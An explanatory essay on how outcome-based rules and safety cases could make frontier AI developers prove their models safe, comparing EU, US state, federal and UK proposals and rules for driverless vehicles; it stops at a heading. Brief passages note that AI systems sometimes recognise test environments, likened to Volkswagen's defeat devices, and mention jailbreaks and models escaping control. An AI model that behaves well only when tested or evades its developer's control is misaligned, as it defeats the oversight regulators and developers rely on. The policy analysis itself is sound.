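# What a developer must prove under performance requirements for frontier AI

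## Outcome-based rules and the safety case

A performance requirement is a rule that states the outcome a company must achieve and leaves the method to the company. Limits on car exhaust work this way, and so do many rules for buildings, food and nuclear plants. Several proposals for governing frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) take the same form. A developer under such a rule has to show that its model is safe enough, usually by writing a safety case, which argues step by step from evidence that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose, in a particular setting, are low enough to accept. Engineers in nuclear power, petrochemicals and transport were writing safety cases decades before anyone proposed one for a language model.

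### Three kinds of rule

A regulator who wants less of some harm can fix the means, the result, or the company's own procedures for managing risk.

Prescriptive requirements, also called design or technology standards, fix the means of compliance. For example, a building code may list the materials a builder can use and the grade of each. An exhaust limit instead fixes the result. The law professor Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that a carmaker can meet such a limit by adjusting the fuel mixture or the compression ratio, making the car lighter or adding a control device.

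Management-based rules require a company to identify its own hazards, decide how to control them and document that it has done so. American meat and poultry plants have worked under such rules since 1997. Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004) describes how each plant identifies the points where contamination can enter, sets a limit for each point and monitors it. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) reports similar schemes in Australian workplace safety, American mining and British railways.

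Here is one AI risk, help with biological weapons, under each kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | What it fixes | How the rule might read |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The technique | Remove the listed virology papers from the training data and run an approved filter on every answer about pathogens. |
| Performance | The result | Keep the risk from biological weapons built with the model's help below 1 in 100,000. |
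| Management-based | The procedure | List the ways the model could help someone build a biological weapon, assign a control to each, test the controls every quarter and keep the records. |

The wording is invented, but the threshold of 1 in 100,000 comes from *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal to make AI developers show regulators that they keep large-scale risks below set levels. The paper gives the number only as an illustration and doesn't specify a time period. A developer would need to know whether the limit applies per year or per model before testing anything. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) has a fuller example, in which the probability of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be below 1 in 10 million per year.

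Real rules often combine design and performance requirements. American railway regulators, for example, require train cars to have a crash-absorbing design and also set how much of the impact the cars must absorb in crash tests. Performance requirements also differ in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) gives the example of plants growing beside a railway. One rule could require that vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". Another could require that it stay at least three feet from the track. The first rule is close to what the regulator cares about, but a railway and an inspector can disagree about whether the railway has met it. An inspector can check the second with a tape measure, though a tall bush four feet away may still block the driver's view. AI regulators face the same choice between requiring "no unacceptable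 risk of catastrophe" and requiring "a score below 20% on this test".

### Who must show what, and how convincingly

An inspector can check compliance with a prescriptive rule against a list, for example by confirming that a required filter is installed. A performance requirement provides no such list, so someone has to establish that the outcome holds. That work tends to fall to the company, which knows the design and holds the data. May writes that the new system in meat plants moved the burden of demonstrating adequate performance to plant operators. The inspection service planned for its staff to verify that the plants' own systems produced safe meat instead of detecting problems themselves.

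An outcome-based rule shifts the legal burden to companies only if they must show compliance before they sell. Without that duty, a government could set an outcome, let everyone sell, and sue the companies it catches violating the rule. American vehicle law does impose the duty. Manufacturers must certify that their cars meet the emission standards, and every car sold needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. When the EPA stopped trusting Volkswagen's diesels in 2015, it could therefore keep new ones off the market without winning a lawsuit. It refused to certify the 2016 models, which halted their sale, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016).

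The burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. A civil claimant and a criminal prosecutor both carry the burden, but the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not, while the prosecutor must remove reasonable doubt. For AI, Buhl and colleagues place the burden on the developer by assuming that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. The word "convincing" doesn't specify the standard. If a law assigns the burden but sets no standard, developers have to guess how much testing is enough, and two regulators could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

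To "prove" safety in this setting, a developer must make a reasoned case from tests, analysis and experience that leaves a tolerable amount of doubt, much as an engineer does for a bridge, rather than give a mathematical proof. *Affirmative safety* divides a formal approach into two steps, which are to find a precise statement whose truth would be evidence of safety and then to prove it. Researchers can do both for narrow properties, for instance that a model's output stays the same when someone alters the input very slightly. But in 2024 the paper found few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems. Better tools for finding proofs speed up the second step, but the first is the obstacle. Nobody has a set of axioms for whether a model gives anyone meaningful help with a weapon, which depends on who the users are, what they already know and what equipment they can get.

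### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Performance requirements normally limit residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all the safety measures.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no safeguards would lead to a serious biological attack with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, and that filters and account checks stop 99 out of every 100 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The residual risk is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per year. If the safeguards in fact stop only 90 out of 100, the residual risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times higher. The safety case therefore depends on whether the safeguards stop 99 attacks out of 100 or only 90, and on whether the testers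 were as skilled and patient as real attackers will be.

Residual risk is never zero, so someone has to choose an acceptance criterion, the highest level of risk at which a system counts as safe enough. British regulators often use a test of reasonable practicability instead of a fixed number.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective becomes the top claim of the case once the developer asserts that the system meets it. A very small case might run:

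- Claim: releasing this model keeps the yearly risk of a biological attack below the limit.
- Argument: untrained people cannot make a pathogen even with the model's help, and trained people gain nothing from it that they lack today.
- Evidence: a laboratory trial comparing novices with and without the model, and a review of its answers by virologists.
- Scope: access through the developer's own service only, for one year, or until further training exceeds 10% of the original computing power.

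The limits in the last line are adapted from the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who would require a new safety case once the model exceeds those limits.

Without the argument line, the case would be a test report with a conclusion attached. A reader could accept every result and still wonder why the failure of some novices over a few weeks is evidence about what a determined group could do in a year. The argument has to supply that reason. In a full-size case, the top claim splits into many smaller ones, each with its own evidence, and authors often draw the whole case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

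The top claim must also concern an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and it could be true of a dangerous model. For the same reason, Buhl and colleagues distinguish safety cases from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which are company-wide policies that set out the precautions different capabilities call for. A developer that shows it followed its own framework must still explain why a model that stays under the framework's thresholds is safe enough.

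After the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the model should be released. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they create false assurance. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Their opinion is some evidence, but many of them write safety cases for a living and may be biased.

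### What performance rules do well and badly

Performance requirements are attractive because they are flexible. A company can look for the cheapest way to reach the required outcome, and the rule still applies after a change of technology that would make a prescriptive rule obsolete. This is a serious advantage in AI, where methods change within months. American presidents of both parties have told agencies to prefer such rules.

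Little evidence supports the preference for performance standards. In their article, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead summarise a 2002 workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen agencies. They asked the participants, searched the literature and queried an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese still called the reasons for using such rules "largely theoretical and conjectural". Most of what follows therefore rests on case histories and the experience of people who have run these regulatory systems.

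Showing that an outcome holds costs money, and small firms in particular may prefer to be told what to do. Governments and trade bodies respond with codes of practice, which are officially voluntary but can in practice become the prescriptions that the performance rule was meant to replace. A regulator that insists on approving the simulation a company uses to predict its performance has a similar effect.

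Prediction is the larger difficulty, because the worst hazards of frontier AI are rare and catastrophic, like reactor meltdowns. A smokestack monitor measures emissions continuously, so checking compliance only requires reading it. But nobody can measure the rate of meltdowns at a new plant, so the company has to predict it from models that cannot cover every scenario. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company presents its own analysis more favorably than a disinterested reader would. As the models become more complex, fewer outsiders can check them, and the agency has to rely more on the company's word.

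All of this assumes that the regulator can judge the evidence. May reports that many American meat inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to assess the plants' new systems. One ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat.

Outcome-based rules worked out worse for houses in New Zealand. The Building Act of 1991 set broad objectives, did not require inspections during construction, and let developers choose between the local authority and a private certifier. Neither could judge how new kinds of cladding would perform, and the walls let in water. An early account by May cites reports of up to 18,000 affected homes, and Coglianese later put the number of buildings at up to nearly 90,000. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimated liability of $11.3 billion.

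According to Zuccollo and Hensen, previous reviews had blamed the performance-based law itself. May disagrees, and a comparison with Vancouver gives him decent support. Vancouver had similar trouble with exterior cladding, but the authorities there suspended its use until Canada had updated its code. Leaks happen under both kinds of rule in wet climates. In New Zealand the problem grew into a crisis because the government had not invested in people who could hold builders accountable for results. May calls this accountability the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation.

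A product can also pass its test without achieving what the test was meant to ensure, even when no one cheats. American regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers built air bags that passed, but those air bags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese also gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles, which adults found so hard to open that many left them open.

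### The car that recognised the test

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them in normal driving, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were genuine, but they gave almost no information about how much the same car emitted on the road.

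Regulators missed this for nearly seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, tested two of the cars on the road and got results that did not match their laboratory results. The EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. It later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. By July 2026 the scandal had cost it more than 32 billion euros in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

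The EPA had seen a very similar case in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads of the official test but to save fuel on the open road, as Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Those engines released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. Yet the EPA did not announce routine screening for such "defeat devices" until September 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen of using them.

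Courts are still working out what counts as a defeat device. In July 2026 the High Court in London largely sided with five carmakers in a suit over their diesels. The judge held that the term covers only devices with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the emission controls behave differently when they detect the test, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The claimants' lawyers were considering an appeal.

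A definition that depends on purpose would fit an AI model badly. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but a model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. *Affirmative safety* cited evidence in 2024 that AI systems sometimes recognise a testing environment. The road testing that exposed Volkswagen would also be harder to copy for AI. Testing two cars was enough because Volkswagen's cars polluted on every ordinary drive, but a model that misbehaves once in ten million conversations could pass a great many tests under ordinary conditions.

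## What AI laws and proposals require developers to show

A developer that must write a safety case needs to start from the text of the rule, because laws that sound alike can differ in what the developer must show, who judges it, how convincing the evidence has to be, and whether the duty comes before training, internal use or release. They also differ in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Few laws state this outright, so a reader usually has to infer it from who is free to act before the question is settled.

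Suppose a developer runs a laboratory trial of whether its new model helps novices grow a virus. Novices with the model complete somewhat more of the steps than novices without it, but the trial is small and the difference may be chance. The model's safeguards block most requests for such help, but two of the twenty testers get past them. These results don't show whether the model is safe to release. Some of the rules below would let the developer release it immediately, while others would require more work first.

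### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

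Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but doesn't specify how far they must reduce them. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further in its Safety and Security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but a company must show compliance whether or not it signs. A company that signs can rely on the Code to do this, while one that doesn't must show "alternative adequate means" of complying.

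A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, its policy for judging and controlling risk, and gives a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then identifies each model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The signatory analyses each risk and compares the result with the acceptance criteria it defined in its framework. For the compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards work less well than it expects. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.

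The signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report before placing the model on the EU market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This is effectively a safety case, and no other law in force requires anything as close to one.

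After the virus trial, the company would have to explain why an ambiguous result and safeguards that can be bypassed still leave an acceptable risk with a safety margin. It could hardly do that honestly, so it would need to run a larger trial, strengthen the safeguards or restrict who can use the model. On paper, then, unclear evidence counts against the developer.

The Code is less strict than this in practice. The company chooses its own criteria, within limits, and the AI Office doesn't license models, so a company with a weak report can still release its model. The burden of proof is on the developer until release, then moves largely to the Commission. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for mitigation measures only if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can seek to restrict or withdraw a model only where that is "necessary and appropriate".

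The Act also contains little about models that a company does not release. One of its recitals excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a model that only does AI research inside the company.

### California, New York and Illinois

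California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for those capabilities and decides whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, which the EU Act does not clearly require.

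SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it handles catastrophic risks, and sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose. It defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. SB 53 is therefore a management-based rule with a publication requirement.

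The developer with the ambiguous virus trial could therefore publish a summary and release the model, if its own framework allowed that. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but would have to prove that the developer departed from its framework or made a materially false or misleading statement. A vague framework is hard to depart from, so the law gives developers some reason to write vague ones. Public criticism discourages this, though it's hard to know how much.

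New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315.

Legislators in California and New York first tried an outcome rule. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, which the governor's amendments removed. Even under these bans, the state, rather than the developer, would have had to prove its case in court by showing that a risk was unreasonable.

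### Federal orders without published criteria

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the letter cited national security and told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the government acted after discovering that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, only days after its release.

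A rule against all jailbreaks would keep nearly every model off the market, because skilled testers with enough time have found ways around the safeguards of nearly every public model. A workable rule would have to specify how hard jailbreaking must be, or what kinds of help a jailbreak must not unlock. Without that, a developer can't tell whether better filters would satisfy the government or whether the problem is the model's abilities.

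The Fable 5 order was apparently not an isolated case. In an August blueprint for federal legislation, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI's president, Brad Carson, accepted that the government must be able to block a release in extraordinary cases, but ARI objected that the June decision did not follow "a clear, rules-based process".

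Pre-release testing is officially voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on 1 June that calls for companies to give the government access to models before release but doesn't make review mandatory (Quartz, 2026). The White House finalised a framework for the testing in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Gold (2026) reported on Democrats' efforts to get answers about it in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

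Under this arrangement, the developer fails to comply whenever officials are worried enough. It must prove that it meets a standard it doesn't know, and it may learn only after release that it has failed. Nobody can write a proper safety case for such a rule, because there is no criterion to put in the top claim.

### Bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which he worked on with Representative Lori Trahan, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The organisation would continually assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", in the words of a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). Developers would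 also have to report catastrophic risks from models used only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost about $30 million, whereas California's law allows $1 million for a violation.

This is closer to a performance requirement than the state laws are, since someone other than the developer must judge whether the result is acceptable. How strict the requirement is depends on what "acceptable" means. If each verifier may decide for itself, a developer could look for a lenient one, though the threat of losing a licence should discourage that somewhat. With the virus trial, a careful verifier would probably withhold a favourable assessment until it saw more evidence.

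In September, senators were debating a different test, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The commerce secretary would be able to request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Lawyers call the obligation to take such steps a duty of care. Developers would have to produce evidence about their own conduct, but a careful developer can still have a dangerous model. A safety case for such a rule would mostly compare the company's precautions with what other developers do.

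Anthropic's own draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. In June 2026 the company had called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). California uses similar numbers to define what a developer must write about, rather than to limit when the government can act.

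The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the developers periodically. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it.

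To block the release, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

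The government would very likely lose a case built on the ambiguous virus trial. It would have to show that the risk was foreseeable, using a study whose result could be due to chance, and that it was imminent, even though the weapon might take someone a year to build. A model that is attacking computers today fits the word "imminent" much better than one that gradually increases the number of people who could make a pathogen.

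Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and that Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would also override state frontier AI laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim nonetheless considers its provisions on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

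Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the bill. The company's head of federal affairs called the language on state law "not precise enough". He also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, so who bears the burden of proof may change.

### Proposals for evidence before release

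*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The fifth is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and the committee notes that this does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model. The committee wants, among other measures, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, powers to halt deployment, and independent checks on safety claims.

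The committee would have the government, accountable to Parliament, decide what risks society should accept. This would fill a gap in the European Code and the American state laws, which largely let developers choose the criteria for their own models. "Safety-proof evidence" is still vague, so a statute would have to replace it with a claim that a developer could support, for example that the model adds less than a stated amount of risk under stated conditions of access.

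Ministers had not committed to this by the end of November. When the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November, Burnham described the day as the start of "a new conversation about AI". In the exchange, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. If the institute is right, a duty that begins at release could come too late for some of the risk, because a model that helps to design its successor, or escapes while doing so, can do harm before anyone sells it. The committee lists weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap.

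*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal, bases its approach on nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models. They would test whether each model's safeguards match its hazard level while the company is still building the model.

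Under this scheme, a developer has to show that its model belongs to a certain level and that the safeguards for that level are in place and work. This is narrower than a full safety case. If the agencies choose safeguards that turn out to be too weak, a developer can comply and still release a dangerous model. Companies would be liable if they knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems, though the proposal presents these penalties mainly as part of its rules for defence AI. The burden of proof depends on whether a company must wait for the examiners' agreement before an ordinary commercial release, which the proposal does not settle.

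OpenAI has proposed that developers show adequate safeguards once their models reach agreed capability thresholds. Its June blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), raises concerns about cyber offence, biological misuse and early signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a reading of the blueprint's provisions, that it appeared the day after the executive order on voluntary testing. A threshold saves developers from building a large case for a harmless model, but it also makes the threshold test the one they gain most from passing. A developer that tries only half-heartedly to draw out its model's abilities may conclude that the model is below the threshold and that no proof is required. In the virus trial, the dispute would be over whether the novices' small improvement counts as crossing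 the threshold.

Many American advocacy groups want the government to write the standard. In a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and require independent audits that companies cannot refuse. The coalition also asked for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", but left the content of the standards to later rules.

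### Who should carry the burden

The simplest reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they already hold the evidence and can run another test far more cheaply than a government department can. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly argued that the duty to prevent harm belongs with whoever is best able to prevent it. The committee was mostly worried about developers passing liability on to the businesses that use their models, but its reasoning applies equally well to requiring proof before release.

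Delaying release when evidence is unclear also gives developers better incentives. A developer that can release anyway has little reason to clarify the evidence with a larger virus trial, which might find a real effect. If it has to wait, it will pay for the larger trial. But it will still prefer trials that come out well, so someone independent has to check them.

How much doubt to tolerate depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a model is unsafe. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model and B the benefit lost by holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when p is greater than B/(B + L). If the two losses are equal, this threshold is 50%, about the same as the civil standard of proof. If the loss from an unsafe release is 99 times the loss from a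 needless delay, the threshold falls to 1%. In that case, a court that required the government to prove danger on the civil standard would still allow the release of a model with a 40% chance of being unsafe.

For catastrophes, L is plausibly much larger than B, and releasing model weights, unlike delaying a release, is irreversible. But B is not small, because a model that could help someone attack a hospital's network may also help the hospital find its weak points first. A block also prevents less harm if a rival releases a similar model a few months later. The Commons committee observes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly release their weights. A British rule that kept a model out of Britain would do little to stop an attacker elsewhere from using it.

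The risk that a regulator will abuse its power is another argument against putting the burden of proof on developers, but it isn't a good reason to put the burden on the government. A regulator that must be convinced by the evidence could refuse to be, for political reasons or to favour a competitor. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and the June order makes the fear understandable. But published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal would restrain an arbitrary regulator as well as putting the burden on the government would. A court could review whether the regulator had followed its own rules without having to decide whether a model is dangerous.

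Some opponents go further and argue that a strict standard amounts to a ban, because a frontier model has too many uses to test them all and nobody can prove that something will never happen. They usually cite American nuclear power as a warning. The federal regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand for electricity were also major reasons.

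Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers can reply that doing so doesn't determine how high the standard is. American drug makers have had to show that new drugs are safe since 1938 and that they work since 1962, and the Food and Drug Administration still approves dozens in a typical year, each for stated uses at a stated dose. An AI developer can similarly narrow its claim, for instance to vetted users, through its own service, for six months. If it cannot support even that claim, the rule is meant to prevent the model's release, and the developer can try again with better safeguards or evidence.

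This reply answers the general objection, but it doesn't justify every rule. A law that required developers to prove that the chance of catastrophe across all possible uses was at most one in ten million would be a ban today, because no existing test could support that figure, and lawmakers who propose one should admit this. Europe offers some evidence that a milder burden is workable, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code of Practice and continued to release frontier models. The evidence is weak, because they set most of their own criteria and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Still, the most defensible approach seems to be to require the developer to convince an independent reviewer, before release, that the model meets a criterion that the government has published and that a good developer could meet.

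### The rules compared

| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | Before which act | Standard | Who loses if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | The Commission's AI Office | Release; the Code also covers development and use | Mostly the developer's own criteria, with reasons | Developer before release, largely the Commission afterwards |
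| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | It has published a framework and follows it | The public and state authorities | Release; regular summaries on internal use | The developer's own framework | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in California | The public and state authorities | Mainly release | The developer's own framework | The state |
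| US federal orders (2026) | Unknown | Commerce Department, in the Fable 5 case | Release, or continued access after it | Unpublished | Developer |
| Senators' duty of care (under discussion) | It takes reasonable steps to prevent harm | Commerce secretary | On request | Reasonableness | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Its mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable | A licensed verifier | Continuing assessment | "Acceptable levels" | Probably the developer |
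| Anthropic's draft bill | Little; it must undergo evaluations | Registered evaluators, then a court if Commerce sues | Periodic evaluations | Government must show an imminent risk above the casualty or damage limit | Government |
| Coalition letter published by ARI | It meets binding standards | Independent auditors | Internal and external deployment | For government to set | Not stated |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Its safeguards match the model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company | While it builds the model | Safeguards that agencies list for each level | Not stated |
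| *Guardrails for growth*, from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Evidence of safety | Public authorities | Release | Acceptable risk, for government to define | Developer, by implication |
| OpenAI's proposal | Its safeguards are adequate | Government | Once the model reaches an agreed capability threshold | Adequacy | Developer above the threshold; below it there is nothing to show |

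## How makers of driverless vehicles prove safety

The rules for driverless vehicles are the closest thing to a working performance requirement for a system built on machine learning. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments agree on common rules for cars, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of the driving, at least under certain conditions. Both sets state how safe the system must be and make a safety case the main way to show it. Only one set is binding, and it isn't in force yet, so evidence of how such proof works in practice comes mostly from Waymo and Cruise, two companies that put driverless taxis on American roads under looser rules.

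### Two UN rules with different legal force

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 have largely the same technical requirements, but Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that their legal effect differs. The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, and it binds the countries that apply it. An authority in one of those countries must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, and the others recognise that approval. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

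The binding regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected start date for the rules as about a month after publication, which was too early for the binding one.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) led the American delegation to the UN forum. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 treaty should start the process of adopting all or part of the template, and give their reasons in writing if they can't. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. American manufacturers certify their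 own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which suits a crash test better than a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, may add a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027.

Some states, including California, require a permit for driverless cars. But no federal official has to read a company's safety case before its cars carry passengers. NHTSA can force a recall if it finds a defect, so at the federal level the burden of proof is largely on the government.

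China's delegate told the UN working group that the country's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, builds on the draft template and adds more detailed provisions, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) record. For example, the standard specifies where a car must stop when something goes wrong: at the roadside without blocking traffic, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard came out on 30 July and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

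### The required level of safety

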